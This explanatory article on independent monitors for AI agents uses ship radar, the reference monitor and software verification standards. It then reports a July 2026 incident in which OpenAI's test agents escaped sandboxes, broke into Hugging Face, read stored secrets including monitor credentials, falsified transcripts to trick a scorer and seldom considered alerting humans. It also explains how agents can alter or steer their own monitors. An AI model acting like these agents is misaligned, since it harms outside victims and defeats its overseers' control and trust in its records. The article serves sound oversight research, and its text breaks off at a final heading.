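# Independent witnesses for AI systems: monitors that the watched system cannot reach

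## What makes a monitor independent

AI monitoring means recording what an AI system does and checking the record for conduct that its developers or users did not want. It matters most for agents, which are language models connected to tools so that they can run commands, edit files and send messages while people look at few of the steps. The monitoring usually runs on the same servers as the agent, under the same accounts, and reads the same files. An agent with enough access to do useful work may therefore also have enough access to change the record or stop the program that reads it. The July 2026 attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, made this worry concrete.

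An independent witness is an observer that the watched agent cannot reach. People who want one disagree about whether to put it inside the developer's own systems, in records that nobody can secretly rewrite, in separate physical devices, or in outside organisations. They all need an account of what makes a witness independent, and engineers in other fields worked out most of one long before AI agents existed.

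### The transponder and the radar satellite

Many ships carry an automatic identification system (AIS) transponder, which broadcasts the ship's position by radio. The crew controls the transponder, so a crew that wants to fish where it isn't allowed can switch it off or make it broadcast a false position, but it cannot switch off a radar satellite.

In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) tried to match 23.1 million vessel detections to 53 billion AIS positions from 2017 to 2021. The detections came from radar images taken by the European Space Agency's Sentinel-1 satellites. Between 72 and 76 per cent of the industrial fishing vessels had no match in the public AIS data, compared with 21 to 30 per cent of transport and energy vessels.

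The three-quarters of fishing vessels missing from the AIS record were not necessarily hiding. Rules on who must carry a transponder differ by country, vessel size and activity, satellites pick up AIS signals badly along some coasts, and some governments restrict the data from receivers on shore. Paolo and colleagues use the neutral phrase "not publicly tracked" for all of these cases. But the comparison shows that the gaps followed a pattern, so the AIS record misrepresented where fishing took place as well as understating how much there was. AIS data alone suggest that Europe and Asia do about the same amount of industrial fishing, whereas the radar images put 70 per cent of all detected fishing vessels in Asia. The densest fishing in the world between 2017 and 2019 took place off the western side of the Korean Peninsula, and nobody had mapped it.

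The radar has limits too. The images cover a little over 15 per cent of the ocean, though more than three-quarters of industrial activity happens there. The satellites pass over a given stretch of coast about every six days and miss most vessels shorter than 15 metres. An image shows a vessel's presence and rough length, but its name still has to come from AIS. The transponders also helped to calibrate the radar. To estimate how many ships the radar misses, the researchers took vessels whose own broadcasts placed them inside an image within two minutes of its capture, and counted how many the radar had found. It had found over 95 per cent of those longer than 50 metres. Self-reports were therefore still useful once an outside record existed, and they could now be checked, at least for the ships that made them.

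### One agent, one log, one monitor

A small computing example has the same structure. A company runs a coding agent on a server and gives it a shell, a program that runs typed commands. A logging program on that server writes each command and its result as a line in a file. Another program reads the file once a minute and emails an engineer if a line looks wrong.

The *watched system* is the agent and the software it runs in. An *interface* is any path by which the watched system can read from or act on something else. Here, the interfaces include the shell, the network, the log file and any account the watched system shares with other programs. A *monitor* is anything that observes the watched system and reports on it, whether or not it is independent. The program that reads the log is a monitor. The *capture point* is where an event is first recorded, which here is the logging program.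 A *witness* is a monitor whose evidence the watched system cannot alter, withhold or steer through its interfaces.

The log reader fails every part of that definition of a witness. If the agent's account can write to the log file, the agent can change or delete lines. It can withhold evidence by acting through a program the logger does not cover, changing the logger's settings, stopping the reader, or redirecting the alerts. It can also steer the reader without touching any file that is off limits, because the log consists largely of text the agent produced. If the reader is a language model, it may respond to that text as well as assess it. The agent can also look up the reader's rules and see that it runs once a minute. If the engineers use the agent for routine server upkeep, they may have asked it to maintain its own monitor.

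None of this requires a hostile agent. An agent told to free up disk space might delete the log because the log is large.

Now suppose the engineers send each line, as the logger writes it, over a one-way link to a second machine, and move the reader there too. The second machine has its own administrator accounts and accepts new lines but no commands. Storage and reading are now *out-of-band*, meaning they happen over a separate path from the one the watched system uses. The table shows the effect of this change, and of also moving the capture point off the server, for instance into network equipment that records the server's traffic.

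| What the agent could do | Everything on one server | One-way copy to a second machine | Capture point outside the server as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change or delete past lines | Open | Closed once a line has left | Closed |
| Stop or reconfigure the monitor | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Read the monitor's rules | Open | Closed if the rules exist only on the second machine | Closed on the same condition |
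| Keep an event from becoming a record | Open | Open | Closed for events that cross the new capture point |
| Produce text that misleads the reader | Open | Open | Narrower, since traffic records hold less free text |
| Influence the people or accounts that run the monitor | Open | Open if the two machines share administrators | Open on the same condition |

People tend to forget the capture point. A one-way link faithfully copies whatever the logger wrote, but the logger still runs on the agent's server. The copy still helps a little. If the second machine expects a signal every few seconds, a logger that stops leaves a visible gap, so an engineer learns that something happened, though not what. If the logger keeps running but some events never reach it, there is no gap.

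Moving the capture point outward closes this path. As a rule, a capture point farther from the watched system is harder to interfere with, but its records mean less on their own. Network equipment can record that the server sent two gigabytes to an unfamiliar address at three in the morning, but it may not record why, or what the data contained if the connection was encrypted. The radar satellite has the same weakness, since it detects ships without identifying them.

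### The reference monitor, and what a witness can do without

In 1972, a panel working for the United States Air Force faced a version of this problem with human users instead of AI agents. The Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would write and run their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes the panel's concern that a hostile user with legitimate access could modify the operating system to bypass or suspend its security controls. Guards, locks and encrypted lines do not stop a user who already has access, and an agent with a shell is in much the same position.

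The panel proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. The list is in effect a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson gives three conditions for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, because otherwise its approvals can't be trusted. It must always be invoked, because any program that bypasses the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same conditions. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

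A commercial machine of the time, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III, shows how the conditions bite. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But to read input or write output a program had to call on the operating system, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended. So the check was not always invoked. Someone might answer that the operating system was the real reference monitor, but with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Several teams had broken into it anyway. Anderson put little faith in such exercises as proof of security: when a team of hired attackers fails, all anyone learns is that the state of the system is unknown. (No known team had failed.)

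A reference monitor sits in the path of an action and can block it. Because a witness only observes, two of the three conditions are looser for it.

Of these properties, a witness needs only tamper-proofing in full, because its record is all it provides. It does not have to be invoked every time. A reference monitor that misses one request has let the forbidden thing happen, but a satellite that passes every six days still produces good evidence about the days on which it passes. A witness can therefore sample, provided that the watched system does not choose the sample. How much sampling is tolerable depends on the claim. One image is enough to show that trawlers entered a marine reserve, but occasional images cannot show that none ever did.

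It matters that the parts of a witness that capture and store data are small. Size matters much less for the part that interprets the data, because people can repeat an interpretation, whereas a reference monitor has to be right at the moment of the request. Paolo and colleagues ran several neural networks over their images, and nobody could verify those networks as completely as the 1972 panel had in mind. But the images stayed the same, and the team reprocessed the whole archive several times while tuning its ship detector. Other researchers can do it again with better tools.

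A witness does not prevent harm. Where harm is quick and irreversible, a developer also needs a mechanism that blocks actions, but the agent learns something about the rules from every refusal. That seems a decent reason to keep witnessing and blocking in separate places.

### Who runs the second machine

The table's last row was about people, and firewalls have little bearing on it. Engineers who build software for aircraft, submarines and spacecraft have a name for the relevant practice, independent verification and validation: a team other than the developers checks that the software matches its specification and serves its purpose. In the 2004 edition of its Standard 1012, the engineers' association IEEE (2005) divided the team's independence into three kinds. (A newer edition, from IEEE (2025), is now the active one.)

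*Technical independence* means the checkers took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem, and either use their own tools or test the ones they share with the developers. *Managerial independence* means they belong to a separate organisation, decide for themselves what to examine and how, and can report their findings without the developers' approval. *Financial independence* means someone outside the development organisation controls their budget, so the developers cannot cut off funds for an inquiry they dislike. IEEE treats independence as a matter of degree, depending on how far a team has each of the three kinds.

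A monitor can have one kind of independence and lack another. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* describes an example from a committee's review of the Space Shuttle's flight software. The safety office at the Johnson Space Center had managerial independence because it reported to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle programme, but it lacked financial independence because the programme paid for part of its work on the software. The most independent arrangement on the committee's scale is that of the Trident submarine programme, where one naval laboratory wrote the software and another checked it. At the other end are teams inside the developer that answer to the same managers as the programmers, an arrangement that "can only barely be thought of as independent".

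Distance also has drawbacks. The Air Force told the committee that the farther a checking team was from the daily work, the later its findings arrived. The committee noted that a checking team within the developer's company can more easily find staff who already know the system, which saves time and money. A witness for an AI system will have the same problems, and how much they matter depends on whether its findings are meant to stop something or to establish afterwards what happened.

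### Adapting the idea to agents

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, carry these ideas over to software that AI agents write. Their starting point is that a coding agent now often writes a program, writes the tests for it, and then reports that the tests pass. They assign three roles (a builder, a verifier and a human who decides on release) and lay down five principles for the relations between them:

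1. Nothing the builder produces, its own tests included, counts as evidence on its own.
2. The verifier keeps its tests from the builder and hands over only examples of failure, so that the builder cannot aim at the tests.
3. The verifier writes its first set of tests from the specification and freezes them before it looks at the program.
4. The verifier demonstrates faults and does not repair them, since a verifier that repairs becomes a second builder.
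5. The report lists what nobody verified, and a human makes the decision.

They also adapt the three kinds of independence in the IEEE standard. Technical independence means that the verifier does not share the builder's conversation, reasoning or files, and may be a different model. Managerial independence means that the builder's own control loop does not start, configure or stop the verifier. They replace financial independence with independence of incentives, because a verifier that is rewarded when the builder succeeds has the builder's motives.

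They also tested part of this by having an agent build three small services and measuring how many of 46 deliberately planted faults different sets of tests would catch. The builder's own tests caught 85.1 per cent, while tests by the same model in a fresh context, with no access to the builder's conversation, caught 95.4 per cent. The two tied on 34 of the faults, the fresh verifier did better on 11, and the builder did better on one (p = 0.006). The builder tended to miss faults planted in things it had done correctly. In the documents service, for example, it correctly tied a safeguard against double payment to the user and not to a single login session, but it did not test this, so its tests missed a planted fault that tied the safeguard to the session.

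A verifier from another company did no better than the builder's own tests, at 85.1 per cent. This result is weak evidence because Sion and April compared only one pair of models, and the second may just have been weaker at the task. Finding out whether different models share blind spots would take a different kind of evidence. A larger limitation is that the builder never produced a faulty program, so every fault was artificial, and the study did not test a builder that works against its verifier. The study therefore supports the value of a fresh viewpoint but provides no evidence about tampering.

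In the study, the software that ran the verifier's tests could not execute a common type of test and recorded each of these as a failure. This accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that the researchers had first counted as invalid. The problem was discovered because the builder was shown the supposed failures and correctly disputed them. A witness that never lets the watched side answer would have kept the error. The 1972 condition about smallness also applies here, since the fault was in the software that ran the tests and not in the model.

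### Four questions to ask of any witness

Someone who doesn't know much about the technology can apply most of the above by asking whether the watched system can write to the witness, read it, predict it, or affect who runs it.

A monitor is not a witness if the watched system can write to it, though it may still be useful for other purposes. Writing here means changing the record by any means other than doing the thing recorded. The definition excludes ordinary activity because every witness takes in something that the watched system produced. A ship that sails into a radar's range changes the image, as it should. An agent writes to the witness when it edits a line of its log or adds text meant to sway the reader.

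Letting an agent read a monitor's rules also does damage, though more slowly, because the agent can learn what escapes them. Sion and April withhold the verifier's tests for this reason. The record can be open to the watched party as long as that party cannot change it. Sentinel-1's images, for example, are available to anyone, including shipowners, and this does not weaken them as evidence because the owners cannot change them.

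A monitor can be secret and still be predictable. The satellites keep to fixed orbits, so a crew could work out when they will pass overhead and be elsewhere at those times. Unlike a satellite, a software monitor can check at random times with very little computation. If the watched system can predict when a monitor will check, the evidence is still sound for the moments it covers, but it does not support conclusions about the moments in between.

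The question of who runs the monitor covers the IEEE standard's managerial and financial independence, as well as forms of influence specific to agents. An agent's control loop may launch the monitor, or the agent may hold the password of the monitor's administrator. Managers may also rely on an agent's summaries when they decide whether the monitor is worth its cost, and a one-way link does not prevent that influence.

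Whether a device is a witness or only a monitor can depend on the claim. Suppose the administrators of the second machine have no connection with the agent's server. The log on that machine is then a witness for the claim that nobody changed its lines after they left the server, but it is only a monitor for the claim that those lines include everything the agent did, because the agent can still reach the place on the server where they are created.

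## What the 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed about who sees what

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production servers of Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out, but it did not know whose they were. OpenAI had seen similar agents misbehave inside its own systems weeks earlier, but did not connect its agents with the break-in until July 20. Outside investigators then read OpenAI's records and found that agents had falsified some of them.

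The dates of events on OpenAI's side come from the company's own technical report on the incident, published in August. Confirming them was not part of the outside investigators' remit.

### From a test to a break-in

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. OpenAI gave the tasks to agents running on two models: GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also offers to customers, and a research model that it had trained for persistence and did not intend to release. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work to measure the most the models could do.

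Every agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment with no direct connection to the internet or to other agents. But the sandboxes shared a service that supplied software packages. Agents found that they could use it to leave messages for each other and, later, to reach the internet. The package service was therefore a much wider interface than OpenAI had intended.

Many of the agents may have had no honest way to finish their tasks. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, and some turned to Hugging Face because they inferred it might hold related material. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet, and on July 11 they got into the company's production systems.

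| Date | What the agents did | Who noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet | A team at OpenAI |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the package service and probed the network | OpenAI's monitoring tool |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the package service until it failed | OpenAI's monitoring systems |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again, through the rebuilt service | No alert that OpenAI reports |
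| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion on July 16 |
| July 19 | Took over parts of OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI's monitoring tool |

### Three warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had three chances to act before any agent entered Hugging Face's servers. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI does not say what the team did about it.

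On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something in the research environment was checking which machines on the network would answer. The responders traced this to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The staff on call still advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

A week later the agents' traffic brought the package service down. Responders investigating the outage found an unauthorised user account and other signs that agents had administrator control. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version went online on July 6 and the cyber tests resumed on July 7. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) on July 8. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response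 did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered, although responders had identified it on June 27.

A more independent monitor would not obviously have helped. The tool that raised the June alert worked, and the people who read the alert understood much of it. They then made a poor decision, and the people who made the next decision did not have the information they had learned. An outside organisation with the same alert might have decided differently because it would have had no test to finish, but that is a guess about judgement and has little to do with whether agents could tamper with the record.

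OpenAI had also limited its monitoring of models' *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it acts or answers, mostly to agents its staff used for coding. It now says that the wider monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim relies on hindsight, and an alert might not have stopped the break-in, because the June 27 alert shows that staff can receive a warning and let the run continue.

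### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face could not see the agents' reasoning and did not know that a test was under way, but it had security data from its own servers. SecurityBrief UK reported that a language model searched that data for signs of trouble, and that several signals together exposed the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intruder as an autonomous AI agent system that had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the company had not worked out which model was behind the attack, or whether the attackers were using a commercial service or a model that anyone can download.

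Later in July, Hugging Face published a much fuller reconstruction. It covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters, from the early hours of July 9 to the afternoon of July 13. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it recovered the actions from the agent's logs on an outside code sandbox, rather than from its own logs. The agents had taken over this sandbox, a rented environment at the cloud company Modal, and used it as a base.

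That makes the reconstruction unusual evidence, because the most detailed record on the victim's side came from a machine that the watched system could write to. The agents had full administrator rights on the sandbox, according to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026). The record therefore doesn't meet the previous section's definition of a witness's record, and Hugging Face's analysts did have to separate real damage from decoy activity. The company's own security data fits the definition better, at least as evidence that somebody had broken in.

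The reconstruction still seems to include events that OpenAI dates later. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face dates the first recovered administrator-level command on an outside sandbox to 04:01 UTC on July 9. OpenAI's table of events lists the first confirmed administrator-level access to the Modal sandbox at 11:34 that morning. If both entries refer to the same sandbox, the victim's timeline places this access seven and a half hours earlier than the timeline from the company running the agents. OpenAI's entry is for confirmed access, which may explain some of the difference.

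### How the two companies' evidence met

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17, the day after the disclosure, to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert that eventually led to the answer came two days later and concerned different actions. Agents were taking over parts of OpenAI's own research systems, activity that OpenAI says did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity at 12:03 UTC on July 19. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. OpenAI does not describe any agent using the monitoring credentials, and the damage they would have allowed depends on permissions it has not published. The alert came before the agents had those credentials, but it would be unwise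 to rely on that happening again.

While following up the alert, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account on another company's service. On July 20 they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, and that its investigation had found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account.

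Hugging Face's evidence therefore included a server name that pointed to OpenAI but had not yet led to an identification. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the name. It may have meant little to someone who did not know which company's tests used that server, though OpenAI's staff could recognise it at once. OpenAI had records of everything from the first message in May onwards, but nothing in its account suggests that anyone searched them for Hugging Face before July 20. The two companies could be sure only after they had compared credentials, server names and accounts.

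This took nine days from the first break-in and depended on OpenAI choosing to make the call. A developer that preferred not to know could have replaced its passwords, closed the alert and left the victim with an unexplained server name. An outside record makes that choice riskier, because somebody else may eventually work out what the name refers to.

### The outside investigation

On July 29, OpenAI let in three investigators. Two were from METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced AI systems can do, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned during three visits to OpenAI totaling six days.

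OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them found the main message board, and between July 8 and July 13 they posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents with different tasks divided the work, handed notes to successors when their budgets ran low, and sometimes ruined their chances on a task to test an idea for the others.

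Every agent on that board could see what the others were doing, and many wrote in their reasoning that this went beyond their task. The investigators ran an automated search of all the transcripts (the stored records of each agent's run, including its reasoning, commands and results) for agents that thought of alerting a human. They found between three and six, and none of those followed through, so at least in this case, having many agents did not produce a witness. One agent dismissed the idea because reporting was not its task, and others saw no easy way to report anything.

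The transcripts also changed the account of the agents' motive. Hugging Face had concluded that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed more interested in learning how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it. The two accounts differ in emphasis. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an automated analysis tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as looking for solutions or for records of earlier attempts. Hugging Face had come fairly close with far less evidence, although it published its conclusion only after OpenAI had said publicly that the agents were its own.

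### What OpenAI chose to show

Wijk and colleagues took no fee, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis, a benefit they value at about $400,000. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, whether they worked together or hid their actions, and whether the test contributed. The period ran from June 26 to July 13.

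Those terms left out much of what would show who noticed what. The May sightings and the July 19 takeover of OpenAI's own systems fell outside the dates covered. The June 27 alert fell within them, but the terms also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. So the outside report gives strong evidence about the agents but almost none about the people who were supposed to be watching them.

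OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators wanted to quote more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They stand by their findings, but admit that their wish not to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in affected decisions during drafting and redaction.

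The investigators' access to data improved in stages, which shows how much an investigator depends on whoever picks the records. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test that set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the message board, of which 15 concerned the attack. They searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15 messages and found the agents for only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

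OpenAI then ran a simple search for every transcript that mentioned the message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. When the investigators repeated their test on 100 random messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them and six more to a likely author. This is a good method for any outside witness that has to work from the developer's files. The messages and the transcripts came from separate stores, so the investigators could use each to find gaps in the other and could check that the set was nearly complete without relying on OpenAI's assurance.

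The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems, and they could not question the research model because OpenAI had withdrawn it. Early on, they offered to publish with the smaller set of data and state its gaps plainly, and OpenAI at first accepted. If the work had ended there, the report would have lacked its most important finding about records.

### Records that the agents had altered

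On the third visit, the investigators learned that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained entries with a false command or result. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise.

The agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts to see whether they had captured the flag in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. In the reasoning that the investigators saw, agents discussed altering transcripts to trick the automatic scorer but never to deceive people. However, people later relied on those altered transcripts to find out what had happened.

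Many agents also aimed to remove earlier entries, but the investigators found no case in which one had succeeded by July 13. In the example of the coding agent and its log, only the new lines were vulnerable. Protecting stored transcripts more carefully would not have prevented the false entries, because they were already false when the agents wrote them.

OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate such records affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues say that alterations appeared in the actual transcripts OpenAI gave them. The statements may be about different runs, since OpenAI's comes in a discussion of how the models behaved in training. But it is hard to see how both could be true of the July tests unless OpenAI's monitors use some other record.

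The 7 per cent figure is probably too low. The automated search behind it missed some known cases, including one by the agent that had founded the message board, and it might also have missed subtler changes. The investigators argue that agents were unlikely to go from crude tests to perfect concealment without leaving intermediate cases, and they found none. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on the same kind of automated search.

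The message board is also imperfect evidence, because agents had held administrator control of the service before OpenAI copied its contents on July 20. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete messages but saw none succeed. They think it unlikely that anyone changed the copy in a way that matters, but they could not check because the transcripts from July 19 were outside their scope.

### One of the suspects helped with the reading

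Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and produced well over a thousand pages.

The analysis was often poor. One AI analyst overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. More worryingly, the investigators complained that the model tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look harmless. The first AI analyst to examine the case did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second, asked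 to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

Wijk and colleagues checked selected passages by hand, but they often had to defer to the model's conclusions. They did not catch it lying, and they say they might not have noticed if it had. The broad findings seem reliable enough, because counts of messages and agents come from simple searches that people can repeat. Findings that something was rare or absent deserve less trust, including the conclusion that agents hardly ever tried to hide from humans. That conclusion depends on a model from the same developer recognising concealment.

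### When the outsider may notice nothing

Hugging Face caught the July intrusion, but agents in a separate OpenAI run had also been active on its site on May 26. They used credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online to create a repository there, then set up a small program that relayed their internet traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July attack, and it does not say whether Hugging Face noticed. Actions taken with a real user's credentials can look much like the user's own.

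An Australian case raises the same doubt. An AI agent reportedly accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on June 18, and the government received a report of it twelve weeks later, on September 10. It is not clear from these dates whether the portal's operator had noticed anything in the meantime. If it had, it was in much the same position as Hugging Face, with evidence of an intrusion but without knowing who was responsible. Otherwise, only the side that ran the agent had a useful record, and the government knew nothing until somebody chose to tell it.

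## The case for monitors inside the developer's own systems

In July, Hugging Face could tell that somebody was in its servers, but only OpenAI had the text in which the agents reasoned about the break-in. Developers can cite that difference to argue that the best place for a monitor is inside their own systems. On this view, if an agent might tamper with its monitor, the developer should separate the two more thoroughly within the company, because moving the monitor outside would make it much less useful.

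### What the developer can see

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) makes an early version of the argument. A person can't realistically check 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer, but another language model can read both the code and the chain of thought behind it. The models OpenAI studied often stated their plans openly, in phrases such as "Let's hack", and a second model could flag those plans. OpenAI concluded that reading the chain of thought might be one of the few tools people will have for overseeing models more capable than themselves.

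The developer also has the rest of the context. A command that deletes a folder is routine if the user asked for it and alarming if the user forbade it, and network records alone would not show what the user had said.

A monitor inside the developer's systems can also act before a command takes effect. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an "auto-review" mode in which another model examines any action that needs elevated permissions before it runs. The reviewing model then blocks the action or asks the user to confirm it. Auto-review is therefore closer to Anderson's reference monitor than to a witness. An outsider who receives records the next day cannot intervene before an action runs.

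Monitoring is also cheaper for the developer, which already has the transcripts and the computers to read them. IT Brief Australia reported that OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents covered tens of millions of sessions in its first five months. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them during deliberate tests by staff, and none triggered an alert of the highest severity. The rate was fewer than one alert per ten thousand sessions, which a small team can handle.

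Some of this advantage comes from company policy. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. So developers can show outsiders the chains of thought when they want to. It would be much harder to give outsiders continuous access to every run and the power to stop one.

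### From an agent's action to a person's decision

Most of this monitoring is *offline*, meaning it happens after the agent has acted. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, describes the usual arrangement, in which one model reads transcripts of another model's work and people examine whatever it flags. The table breaks this into steps and lists what a monitor may share with the watched system at each one. The details vary between developers.

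| Step | What happens | What the monitor may share with the watched system |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Software saves the agent's instructions, reasoning, actions and results | The network, and the accounts and settings that launch the agent |
| Automated review | Another model reads the transcript for signs of deception, sabotage or other misconduct | The model family |
| Flag | Software rates the severity, discards some cases and alerts staff about the rest | Messaging services and settings that agents also use in their work |
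| Human review | Staff decide whether the activity is a real concern | Staff and managers, and any AI tools that help them read |
| Response | Staff stop the run, revoke its access or let it continue | Administrator accounts, and managers who want the run to finish |

Engineers can remove many of these links without outside help. They can give the monitor its own accounts and network and use several models as reviewers, though those models may share blind spots. But the last link remains as long as the developer runs the monitor, because the people who respond to an alert work for the company whose project they may have to interrupt.

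### OpenAI's plan after the July attack

OpenAI concluded in its August report that controls for prevention, detection and mitigation must be "robust and independent of one another". An agent that gets through a firewall should still face an alarm that does not rely on the firewall, and staff should be able to shut the agent down even if it has disabled the alarm. OpenAI adds that companies should expect models to attack the control systems themselves. It had good reason to say so, because its agents had obtained credentials for the company's security sensors on July 19.

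Independence here means that one break-in does not disable every control. In the IEEE standard's terms, this is mostly technical independence. OpenAI says that its Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, provides independent oversight and that the company's remedies went through its established governance processes. This lets safety staff escalate beyond a particular project's managers, but only within OpenAI.

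The plan has two kinds of monitoring. One covers the machines, using a common baseline of checks on accounts and networks, extra sensors on individual computers, and decoys that raise an alarm when something accesses them. Automated probes regularly test whether these controls work. OpenAI is also putting high-risk agents behind two separate layers of network isolation, with further controls meant to stop an agent from changing its own boundary.

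The other kind reads the chain of thought. OpenAI wants it to cover every workload in which a model has tools, and has already extended it to evaluations and to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something concerning. The most severe alerts page people at any hour. If the responders can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

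This reverses the burden of proof that applied on June 27, when the staff on call let the run continue. On July 19, the timetable's two consecutive half-hour limits would have led to a pause more than an hour and a half before the agents read OpenAI's stored secrets. But the rule helps only if a person or software rates the alert as severe enough to page the responders.

### Would the production guardrails have caught it?

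OpenAI also claims that the guardrails in its commercial products would have flagged the July activity as unsafe. Its evidence covers several safeguards and doesn't all support the same conclusion.

OpenAI says that its filters for dangerous cyber requests would have flagged high-risk output from the ExploitGym test. This shows that the filters can detect hacking, but they should also flag an agent that attacks only its assigned target, so they may not have been able to distinguish the attack on Hugging Face from the test OpenAI had ordered.

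In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also gave models the standing instructions and surrounding software that Codex uses in production. Their tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall to less than one per cent of its earlier level. That is a large effect, but it concerns prevention and not detection. It might also leave some attackers in a test of this size: one per cent of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack is seven. (This is only a rough comparison, since OpenAI measured the tendency in a new evaluation and not in the original runs.)

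The auto-review result is the most relevant. OpenAI ran the reviewing model over a set of recorded runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI does not say how many runs it tested or how it chose them, and it calls these experiments preliminary too.

To check the claim, an outsider would need a nearly complete set of the runs, or a random sample of that set. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts for the METR and Redwood investigators had gaps, which shows that the choice of runs is a problem. The reviewing model would have to be the version in use before the attack, because engineers can easily adjust a monitor to catch something they have already seen. The outsider would also need to run it on many harmless sessions, because a monitor that flags everything catches every attack but is useless. Each flag would need a timestamp,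 to show whether it came before July 11 and how long a person would have had to respond.

Even a careful replay cannot show how the recorded agents would have reacted to the reviewer, because they never encountered it. Agents that spent days looking for ways around network controls might have responded to a blocked action by trying something else. A better test would rerun the evaluation in a sealed copy of the environment with the guardrails on. The METR and Redwood investigation did none of this because OpenAI's safeguards were outside its terms. OpenAI says that advisers, including the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings, but it does not say whether the guardrail claim was one of them.

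### What two outside reviewers found

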